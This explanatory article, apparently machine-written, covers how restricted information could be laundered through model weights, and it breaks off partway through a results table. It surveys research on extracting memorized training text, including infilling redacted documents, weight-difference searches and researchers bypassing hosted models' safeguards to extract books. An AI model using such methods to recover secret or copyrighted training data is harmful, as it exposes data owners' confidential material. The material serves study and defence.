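# Model weights as a channel for laundering restricted information

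## What it means to launder information through a model

Laundering information through a model means passing restricted information through a machine-learning model so that it reaches new people without its legal label or any visible sign of its origin. Restricted information is information that a contract or law forbids its holder to pass on freely, such as a manufacturer's trade secret, export-controlled technical data, or classified material. The rules that protect such material developed around documents, drawings and conversations. A trained model is a very large file of numbers with no readable sentences in it, but training on restricted documents may enable the model to answer questions, or even recite passages, that it otherwise couldn't.

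Governments have a practical reason to care about this kind of laundering. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models in classified settings could be used on such data but not trained on it. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the results as separate versions for military use. By September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, though tuning a model for military use need not involve classified text. Such a plan raises the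 question of the trained model's legal status as well as who owns the documents, and most of the relevant rules were written before that question arose.

### Weights, training and access

A language model handles text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, describes them as encoding what the model learned in training. Someone who has the weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, can run the model without anything more from the developer.

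Training sets a model's weights by having the model predict the next token of a text. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, distinguishes pre-training, which takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, from later stages that need fewer resources. One of those stages is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The procedure is the same for a public web page and a secret process sheet, and both shift the weights toward predicting similar text.

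Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer doesn't need access to the teacher's training data and may never learn what was in it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from a wholly private model to one whose weights, data and code anyone may reuse. For restricted information, the distinction that matters is between hosted access and weight release. Under hosted access, users send prompts and receive answers through a chat application or programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights and can log requests, filter answers or shut the service down. Once the weights are published for anyone to download, as NTIA points out, others can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. A hosting site can delete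 its own copy but not the copies people have already made. The French company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Models with published weights, called open-weight models, are strong starting points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

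### The contractor's model

In a fictional case, a defence contractor holds 2,000 technical documents of about 1,000 tokens each. Some contain export-controlled technical data, and others contain a supplier's trade secrets, which the contractor has promised to keep confidential. The contractor downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights and fine-tunes it on the whole collection so that its engineers can ask questions instead of searching folders. It then either publishes the fine-tuned weights, or uses the model to generate a large set of answers, trains a student model on them, and passes the student model on.

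The collection is 2 million tokens, or roughly 8 megabytes of plain text. At the common size of two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, about 2,000 times as much. That comparison proves very little, since the weights already hold what the model learned in pre-training. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the new text can be retrieved from them.

For any of the information to reach an outsider, three things must happen. Training must write it into the weights, a release or a student model must carry it outside the organization, and a recipient must read it by asking questions, prompting the model to continue a passage, or working on the weights directly. A failure at any step closes the channel, at least temporarily. If the contractor fine-tunes so lightly that the model picks up only the documents' general style, the model contains nothing useful to an outsider. If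 nobody asks about the supplier's curing process, that information stays unread. But a published file can remain available, and a recipient three years later may have better methods of extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text.

Releasing a model's weights releases everything training stored in them, including information no one at the contractor knew was there. A student model trained on the teacher's outputs receives only what those outputs contain, and the contractor could in principle read them first and remove anything secret.

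Such a review is weaker than it sounds. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model which correctly refuses to reveal a secret still gives away some information about it in its harmless answers. The paper's adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, recovered full Social Security numbers from agents built on two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those secrets were in the models' prompts, so the result does not directly apply to secrets in weights, but it is evidence against treating a refusal or innocent-looking text as proof that nothing has leaked.

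### What can pass

The simplest thing to pass through a model is recoverable content, meaning restricted text or facts that someone holding the model can get out of it. Suppose one of the supplier's sheets gives a curing temperature for a turbine seal. If a recipient can get that temperature from the model, it is recoverable, whether the output quotes the sheet or paraphrases it. Copying is easier to prove when the output is verbatim, but if the temperature is a secret, the number alone may be all a competitor wants.

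Derived benefit is ability that the model gained from the documents, even if none of their content can be recovered. The contractor's model might become better at diagnosing faults in turbines, including ones the collection doesn't cover. A competitor who downloaded it would save months of trial and error without learning any figure from the sheets. Derived benefit can be hard to distinguish from recoverable content. A model that proposes the right curing temperature whenever someone asks it to design a process has disclosed the temperature, even if it fails every question about the sheet itself.

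A model can also provide evidence that a document was used to train it. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given document was in a model's training data. The tester usually has the document already, and so learns nothing new about its contents but may learn that the contractor had it. That fact can be sensitive if it exposes a supply relationship or the existence of a classified programme. The supplier may want this evidence, however, because it could show that the contractor used confidential sheets in a forbidden way.

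### A test of leakage

A correct answer about turbine seals does not establish a leak, because the model may have learned it from a public textbook. The useful measure is how much better a recipient does with this model than with one trained identically but without the restricted documents. Write *R* for the restricted documents, *D* for all the other training data, *A* for the training procedure, and *s*(*m*) for the score that a recipient gets on some task using model *m*. Then

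$$\text{leakage} = \mathbb{E}[s(A(D \cup R))] - \mathbb{E}[s(A(D))]$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the training and in the recipient's attempts. Suppose a recipient puts 100 questions from the supplier's sheets to the contractor's model and gets 40 right, and gets 31 right with the comparison model. The documents account for 9 of the 40. The other 31 came from public knowledge and lucky guesses. The choice of task decides what the number means: questions about figures in the sheets measure recoverable content, while fault diagnosis on unfamiliar turbines comes closer to measuring derived benefit.

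In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) apply the same subtraction to single documents. It is a way to remove what general patterns would predict and isolate memorization, the storage of specific training examples in weights. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. A document's score was how much more accurately models predicted its tokens when it was in their training data than when it was not. A formulaic notice about stock options scored about 0.04, because every model had learned the pattern from near-copies elsewhere in the data. An unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65.

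This way of discounting common text can also hide a secret. If the curing temperature appears in two of the contractor's documents, removing either one leaves the other, and both may score near zero. The comparison model must therefore be trained without the whole restricted set and without every summary or email that repeats it. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, builds this into a test for copyright by "scrubbing" the data of every work that stems from the protected one. This requires knowing which works stem from which, a limitation that Cohen acknowledges. A contractor could probably work that out for 2,000 documents, but nobody could do it with confidence for the trillions of tokens in a pre-training set, so the comparison would miss a secret that had leaked onto the web before pre-training.

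A second difficulty is that the recipient can query the model more than once. An earlier proposal, near access-freeness, checks each prompt separately. On any prompt, the model may be at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely to produce something substantially similar to a protected work as a model that never had access to that work. Cohen proved that a model can satisfy this condition and still enable verbatim copying. In one construction, a user sends a fixed series of prompts and collects *k* bits of the training data from each answer until the text is complete. A fair test must allow as many attempts as a real recipient would have, and published weights allow unlimited attempts.

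Even a well-run comparison measures only what the documents contributed, not whether anyone broke a rule. Cohen cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's objection to near access-freeness, which is that copiers cannot defend themselves by showing that they could have copied the same work from somewhere else. Likewise, a contractor whose model scores zero may have broken its confidentiality agreement by using the sheets for training.

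### How a model slips past a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule defines the information it covers, the acts that count as passing that information on, and the exceptions. Copyright is mainly about copying rather than secrecy, but it illustrates all three parts clearly. In Cohen's summary, it covers original expression but not ideas. It reserves to the owner the right to reproduce, distribute, display, adapt and perform a work. Fair use permits some copying without consent, and independent creation of a similar work is lawful.

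The contractor's model makes each part harder to apply, starting with the covered information. A drawing with an export-control marking is easy to recognise, but no one can point to the part of a 16-gigabyte file that corresponds to the drawing. A court or agency has to decide whether information counts as present in the weights because a recipient can extract it. The student is one step further removed, since its training set may consist entirely of newly written answers. If only derived benefit has passed, there may be no covered information to find.

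The covered act is just as hard to identify. The contractor uploaded a file and never sent anyone a drawing. The recipient typed a question on a private computer and may not have known that the answer was restricted. The three steps of the channel can spread one disclosure over several people, none of whom appears to hand over a document. A rule on uploads will cover the release of weights, but it may not cover a student model that someone else trained through hosted access.

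US export controls exclude information already available to the public without restriction. If the contractor posts its weights on a public site, a later user could argue that whatever the model reveals is now public. Trade-secret protection is similarly weak because it lasts only as long as the information stays secret. Whether an unauthorised release can remove the restriction it violated depends on the wording of each body of law.

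### Intent, and where the word comes from

"Laundering" suggests a plan, by analogy with criminals who run money through a business to hide its source. In 2022, the writer and technologist Andy Baio used the phrase "AI data laundering" for an arrangement in which academic and nonprofit researchers collect data and train models, and technology companies use the results commercially while keeping their distance from the data collection.

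Copyright scholars have applied the idea to model training. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a first model that learns from protected works. Its developer filters obvious copying out of its outputs and uses them to train a second model, whose outputs train a third. A copyright plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. With each generation, the access becomes harder to trace and the similarity looks more like coincidence. Mukherjee and Chang propose shifting the burden of proof to developers. Once a court has held the first model's training unlawful, it would presume that models derived mainly from its outputs or distilled weights are tainted, unless their developers can prove a clean lineage or a cure. They discuss the legal scholar Mark Lemley's warning that a strict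 rule like this could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. Their legal argument leaves open the empirical question of how much protected material survives several generations.

Information can lose its label without anyone planning it. A contractor that fine-tunes a model for its own engineers and later publishes it, because publishing models is common practice, has leaked information by accident, whereas one that trains a student model because the student's data will bear no export markings has laundered it deliberately. The resulting files might be indistinguishable. Intent still matters because legal liability often depends on what a person knew. It also matters for prevention, since a careless firm will use a good filter but a dishonest one will look for a way around it. Thieves could also take weights that a developer meant to keep private, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues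 knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Better tracing would help against both kinds of leak. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list tools for tracing the origin of harmful open-weight models among their research priorities. Developers can already plant identifying patterns in weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model was fine-tuned or distilled from another. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that making these patterns survive later changes to the model is an open problem.

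Secrets are in one respect easier to launder than copyrighted works. Copyright protects wording, so a teacher model that paraphrases everything it learned may remove much of the legal problem. But a trade secret or an item of controlled technical data can be a bare fact. If the contractor's model teaches its student that the seal should be cured for four hours at a given temperature, it passes on the whole secret without copying any of the supplier's wording.

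## How training stores text in weights and how it is read back

Nothing in the training procedure tells a model to remember a document. Training only lowers prediction error, which developers usually measure as the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. For a passage of *T* tokens, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

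With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1 in 256 takes eight.

Suppose one of the supplier's sheets tells workers to cure a turbine seal at 187 °C. A model can predict most of that sentence from general knowledge of English and engineering, but that knowledge doesn't help much with the figure, because many temperatures are plausible. If the model spread its probability evenly over 256 of them, encoding "187" would take eight bits. Training can reduce the number of bits only by adjusting the weights so that 187 becomes more likely in this context. That adjustment stores the figure, even though no single weight holds it and the same weights are also used for other predictions.

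### What makes storage more likely

Training on a passage once changes the weights only slightly, and later updates from unrelated text may partly undo the change. A passage that recurs pushes the weights the same way each time. A larger model can spread these changes over more weights, so they probably interfere less with one another. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier measurements in which extraction rose consistently with both repetition and model size.

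Distinctive wording, such as a part number or an odd heading, is also more likely to be memorized because the model predicts it poorly, which leaves a large error for training to reduce. A formulaic sentence leaves little to memorize because the model could have predicted it anyway. This is why the unusual announcement in capital letters scored much higher than the stock-option notice in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But a large error does not guarantee that the model will store the text, and models still fail to reproduce most of the distinctive passages in their training data.

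When a text appears in training may also affect whether the model memorizes it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studies Pythia, a family of research models with public training data and saved intermediate versions, and reports that much of the memorization happens early in training. That finding concerns models trained from scratch, so it may not apply to the contractor's documents, which are added after pre-training has already set the weights.

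### How much a model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by using text with no patterns to learn. The researchers trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704. The amount a model has stored about a string is 704 bits minus the number of bits needed to encode the string using the model's predictions. As the number of strings grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits did not go to storage.

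The contractor's model has 8 billion weights, which at 3.6 bits each come to 3.6 gigabytes. The 2 million tokens of restricted text, at a generous 16 bits each, take up 4 megabytes, or about 0.1% of that.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar random-data test to another family of models and finds 0.78 bits per weight. Even at 0.78, the restricted text would fill only about half a percent of the model's capacity.

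The model therefore has enough capacity to store the restricted text, but this doesn't show that it has stored it. The contractor's base model was already pre-trained on far more text than it could hold. When Morris and colleagues switched to real web text, models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset outgrew the model's capacity, the model stored less of the individual passages and learned general patterns instead. These experiments didn't test what happens when a model trained on a huge public collection is then fine-tuned on a small restricted one.

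### Reading a passage back

According to Luo and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders with no access to GPT-2's internals could extract hundreds of its training sequences word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

The standard measure since then is discoverable extraction. The tester takes a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, gives the model the first half, and lets it continue by choosing the likeliest token at every step. The test succeeds if the output matches the second half exactly. This yields a yes or a no. In ordinary use, however, a model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Probabilistic extraction asks how likely the right one is. If the second half has *m* tokens, its probability in one sample is

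$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(x_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

and the chance that at least one of *n* independent samples reproduces it is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Small differences in confidence about each token build up quickly over a passage of 50 tokens:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage in one sample | Samples needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 3 |
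| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 |

A model that can hardly ever reproduce the whole sheet might still readily output the only figure on it that matters, because a secret can be much shorter than 50 tokens. If the curing temperature and its unit take up three tokens, each with probability 0.80, a single sample is right about half the time, and the chance that at least one of four samples is right is above 90%.

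The formula counts a success whenever the right text appears, even if no one recognises it. The supplier has the passage and can calculate *q* exactly by running the model over it once, without sampling. A competitor doesn't have the passage, so they have to pick out the right answer from the model's outputs. If the true temperature appears once in 1,000 answers, the competitor has 1,000 candidates and no way to choose among them. If it appears in 40% of answers and no other value exceeds 5%, the choice is easy. To recover a fact, the competitor therefore needs the right answer to appear clearly more often than any wrong one, which is a stricter condition than appearing at least once.

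### Telling recall from prediction

A model can also produce text that it never stored. For example, it may correctly add two numbers without having seen the sum before. Morris and colleagues argue from such cases that output alone doesn't prove memorization. In their experiments on deduplicated web text, once the training set was large enough, extraction succeeded about as often on unseen text as on training text.

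Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, agree that output needs a baseline but think this conclusion goes too far. They object that such work doesn't account for near-duplicates of training text among the supposedly unseen passages. They propose a matched comparison, running the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen. Without this comparison, an earlier method counted a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized because a short, specially optimised prompt could draw it out of Llama 2 13B. The same method also drew out a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after that model's training ended.

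The researchers then tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and close to zero for the unseen ones.

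A matched comparison complements the leakage test described earlier, which compares two models on the same documents. The matched comparison tests one model on two sets of documents, so nobody has to train a second model. The supplier could compare older process sheets with ones written after the contractor's training run, provided the newer sheets resemble the older ones and don't repeat their contents.

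A recipient can easily obtain a short secret, but its brevity also makes a single correct answer poor evidence that the model learned the secret from the sheet.

### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements come from copyright research. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half of the books at random and the other half to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. Moving through each book about 10 characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and counted the next 50 as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating them.

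Average memorization rates were a poor guide to any particular book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, the figure was under 0.4% in every model tested. The researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from only its first few words. They call this an extreme case, and most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

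Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Extractable passages covered 49% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% and 6% in comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. So a low result for one model is weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on the same document.

The controls support these findings. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data left out whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as King James Bible verses, from a book the researchers tested in detail. The Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from four books published after their training ended. In one of those books, no other passage had more than a 10<sup>−13</sup> percent chance of being generated.

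### Near matches

An exact-match test fails if a single comma differs. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token continuation. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data, the standard yes-or-no test succeeded on 0.61%. Counting exact continuations with a probability of at least 0.1% raised the rate to 1.42%, and counting near matches raised it to 2.57%. On 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff, the rates stayed near zero.

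The researchers also tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. Near matching found 1,606 passages that the exact test had missed in the 70-billion-weight version and 76 in the 7-billion-weight version. About 80% of the 1,606 had an exact-match probability of zero under the sampling rule, which considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Many of the differences from the book's text were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

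Because of this tolerance, a process sheet that a model reproduces with altered punctuation still counts as a match. So does a sheet that is correct except for the temperature, even though a competitor might find that sheet useless, or harmful if the wrong figure looked convincing. A supplier therefore has to check the secret values separately, regardless of the overall match.

### Models behind safeguards

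With open weights, a tester can read the probability of every token and control how the model chooses its output. Providers of hosted models limit both, and may add refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these obstacles prevent the extraction of memorized text. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial systems, mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. They counted a passage as extracted only if it was a near-exact match of at least 100 words.

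The best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, while Gemini and Grok produced it without this step. The percentages can't be used to rank the models because the settings differed between them. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and they recovered none of a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs.

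Refusals like the one behind GPT-4.1's 4.0% are hard to interpret. The system stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the rest of the book was missing from the model. The system also sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one. A safeguard of this kind helps the contractor only while the contractor runs the service.

### Rare documents

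Almost all of the striking results concern famous text. *Harry Potter* is quoted and pirated all over the internet, so a model may have seen many of its sentences hundreds of times, while there may be only two copies of the supplier's process sheet.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) provide more relevant evidence because they sampled documents from the models' training data instead of choosing famous ones. They gave three models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from each training collection, then searched the whole collection for each output. Only 0.14 to 0.52% of the outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document. The sample may have included repeated text, so the rate for a document that appears only once may be even lower.

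How much training text a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. Models reproduced much more when given the openings of training documents than when given ordinary sentences, even ones close in subject to the training data. By one measure of near-exact overlap, they reproduced 4 to 57 times as much. With no prompt, or a single common word, models often reproduced as much training text as they did from the openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. A competitor who has never seen the supplier's sheets is therefore at a disadvantage compared with the researchers, who started from the documents.

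If these figures hold, a single restricted document seen once among trillions of tokens would usually be hard to recover. The risk is higher for the contractor, because its collection is small and fine-tuning may pass over it several times, repeating every sentence. Specifications also recur in revisions, test reports and emails. The model is most likely to memorise text that appears on all 2,000 documents, such as a standard header. That header may be harmless, or it may include the name of a programme whose existence is secret. Rare text is not always safe either, since some of the text extracted from GPT-2 in 2021 was rare.

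### When nothing comes out

A contractor's failure to extract its documents from a model may not mean that the weights don't contain them. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues found that extractable passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens and the same weights. On small models, Morris and colleagues could sometimes tell very reliably whether a passage had been in the training data even though they could extract none of it.

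The matched-comparison study by Cooper and colleagues estimated how much Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as a baseline. Passages covering 68.5% of the book had probabilities too high to explain by general predictability, but only 12.3% of the book was recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely of the memorized passages would have taken about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts.

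Extraction within that budget therefore found about 18% of the text that the comparison identified as memorized. Suppose a tester initially thinks a passage is equally likely to be stored or not, and the attack finds 18% of stored passages and never raises a false alarm. A failed attack then lowers the probability of storage from 50% to about 45%. If the attack found 95% of stored passages, a failure would lower it to about 5%. A contractor therefore can't interpret a failed attack without knowing how often the same attack finds text known to be in the weights.

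A test that fails to extract the text can still support the narrower claim that a recipient with the same access, starting text and number of attempts would probably fail too. That may be enough for a hosted service that limits queries and keeps logs. Published weights have no query limits or logs, and further training can restore recall of text that the earlier test failed to extract.

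## What fine-tuning on restricted documents leaves in a model

The contractor's 2,000 documents would make up one in five million tokens in a pre-training set of 10 trillion. In fine-tuning they are the whole training set, and the model usually trains on them several times. Because fine-tuning comes last, no later training on other text weakens its effects. The base model is also public, so anyone who downloads the fine-tuned version can compare the two and work out what changed.

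All of this makes fine-tuning data more exposed than pre-training data. How much of it a recipient can recover depends on how the contractor trained the model and what the recipient already knows.

### Recovering the documents

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a public collection of instructions and answers, using full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They then gave the model 10,000 of the instructions and compared its answers with those in the training data. None matched exactly, and only 152 scored above 0.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. In an easier test on 100 of the instructions, they gave the model the correct answer up to each token and asked for the next one. The model got 83% of the tokens right.

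The gap arises because one wrong token early on can make the whole answer diverge from the training answer. If the training answer is code that starts with "def" and the model starts with "Here's", everything after that will differ too. The 83% overstates how much fine-tuning stored in the model, since the base model would have guessed many of the same tokens.

Li and colleagues built an attack around these early slips. The attack returns to points where the model was unsure, tries the second choice, and uses a base model's answers to help pick among the results. On average, it did about 10% better than repeated direct questions. In one test on mathematical text, it had a BLEU score of 0.463 with an unrelated base model and 0.465 with the true one, compared with 0.387 for direct questions, so the contractor would gain little by hiding which model it started from.

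The attacker must already have part of each training example. On the mathematical data, the average BLEU score was 0.445 when the attacker had the full question and 0.296 with only a quarter of its words. The researchers also tried two attacks that start with no knowledge of the data, collecting 10,000 outputs for each. Software flagged up to 3% of the outputs as matches, but most of the flagged outputs were lists of multiple-choice options, and a manual check found no real match.

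A nearly empty prompt can work better than that. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. The researchers prompted the model with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. That marker appears only in training after pre-training, so it steers the model toward text from that stage. They collected a million outputs and searched for the closest match to each among 939,000 fine-tuning examples.

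Measures that compare strings of characters found almost no near-copies. An embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, found at least ten times as many. In one pair, the generated text reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed most of the wrong answer options. The pair's embedding score was 0.99, and its string score was 0.70.

Such a near-copy of the supplier's process sheet might get the secret temperature wrong, but it could still be valuable as training data. Barbero and colleagues trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with the same model trained on the real set. The model trained on extracted examples scored higher on grade-school mathematics (78% against 74%) but much lower on following precise instructions (50% against 66%). The two models had similar scores on most of the other benchmarks.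 A competitor could therefore get much of the benefit of training on a collection without an accurate copy of any document in it.

Reinforcement learning, like training by imitation, can leave text in a model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and doesn't directly train the model to repeat the questions.

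A recipient who holds a redacted copy of the restricted documents can recover more from a model than one who starts from nothing. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned diffusion language models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. These models can fill a gap anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides of it. When given emails with only the personal details hidden, they recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of those details as when given only the text before the gap. One of them, LLaDA-8B, recovered 40.5% of the email addresses.

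Ordinary left-to-right models are also vulnerable. An attacker can try several candidates in the gap and keep the one that best fits the text after it. With this method, a model of similar size leaked even more. Wang and Asokan trained for five passes to make sure there was memorization to measure, so a model trained for fewer passes might leak less. But courts and agencies do release redacted documents. If a process sheet was released in a lawsuit with only the curing temperature blacked out, the contractor's model might be able to fill it in.

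### Adapters

Many developers avoid full fine-tuning because it takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new table is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α sets the strength of the change. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. For a square table 4,096 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

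In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on GPT-2 models, using scientific papers written years after GPT-2's release. They trained the models on the papers for ten passes, drew 1,000 unprompted samples from each model, and ran plagiarism-detection software on the samples. When each training text appeared 20 times in the data, the software flagged more than half of the samples from full fine-tuning as paraphrased copies. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero at every level of repetition and every model size. Full fine-tuning also scored highest on the task, so the LoRA adapters may have copied less partly because they learned less.

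A near-zero rate in 1,000 unprompted samples is a weak guarantee, and Wang and Li say stronger extraction methods might recover more. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that adapters did not eliminate memorization of medical records but cut it by up to a factor of ten, with negligible loss of accuracy. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B.

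Even a tiny adapter can retain a specific sentence. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 sentences from medical reports of drug side effects. The smallest adapters had rank 1 and 262,144 trained parameters, about 0.004% of the number in the model. Savine then used membership inference, comparing each sentence's probability under the base and tuned models. The test's score is the chance that it rates a random training sentence as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5.

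The rank-1 adapters scored between 0.68 and 0.80, depending on which part of the network they modified. Higher ranks raised the score until it levelled off at a rank of about 50. In a separate test, Savine repeated one sentence 16 times in the training data. With a rank-1 adapter and little randomness in token choice, the model completed the second half of that sentence word for word. With more randomness, it began the same way and then diverged from the original.

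A LoRA adapter could be large enough to hold the contractor's documents. A rank-16 adapter on four square weight matrices in each of 32 layers has 16.8 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 7.5 megabytes, more than the 4 megabytes of restricted text, but researchers have measured that rate only in small models trained from scratch. LoRA probably leaks less than full fine-tuning because it changes the model less, but a developer who raises the adapter's rank, its strength or the number of training passes to get better answers loses some of that protection.

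The effect of model size is less clear. Wang and Li found that larger models copied more after full fine-tuning. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), which tested models that write software, found that smaller ones exposed more of their fine-tuning data. The contractor shouldn't rely on model size to keep its documents safe.

### Subtracting the base model

A recipient who has both the base weights θ<sub>0</sub> and the fine-tuned weights θ<sub>f</sub> can subtract one from the other. The difference, θ<sub>f</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>, is the total change from fine-tuning. If the contractor publishes an adapter as a separate file, the recipient doesn't need to do the subtraction.

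The difference contains no readable text, but a recipient can test documents against it. For any document *x*, the gradient ∇ℓ of the prediction error shows which small changes to the weights would raise that error, so training moves them the opposite way. The score

$$s(x) = -\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

is high if training on *x* would have moved the base model in the direction it actually went. Suppose a model had only two weights and fine-tuning moved them by (3, 1). A document that would push them by (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one that would push them by (−1, 2) scores −1. The first looks more like something the developer trained on.

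In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to search for substitutes for the training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 items from AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. Then they had the fine-tuned model label 10,000 Wikipedia passages and computed how training on each one would change the weights. Picking the 1,000 highest-scoring passages worked badly because many were near-copies of each other. The method that worked added passages one at a time so that their combined effect on the weights matched the direction of the difference between the two models. Because there was no record of the real training run, it also computed these effects at several points on a straight line between the two models' weights.

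To see how good the substitutes were, the researchers trained a new model on them and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
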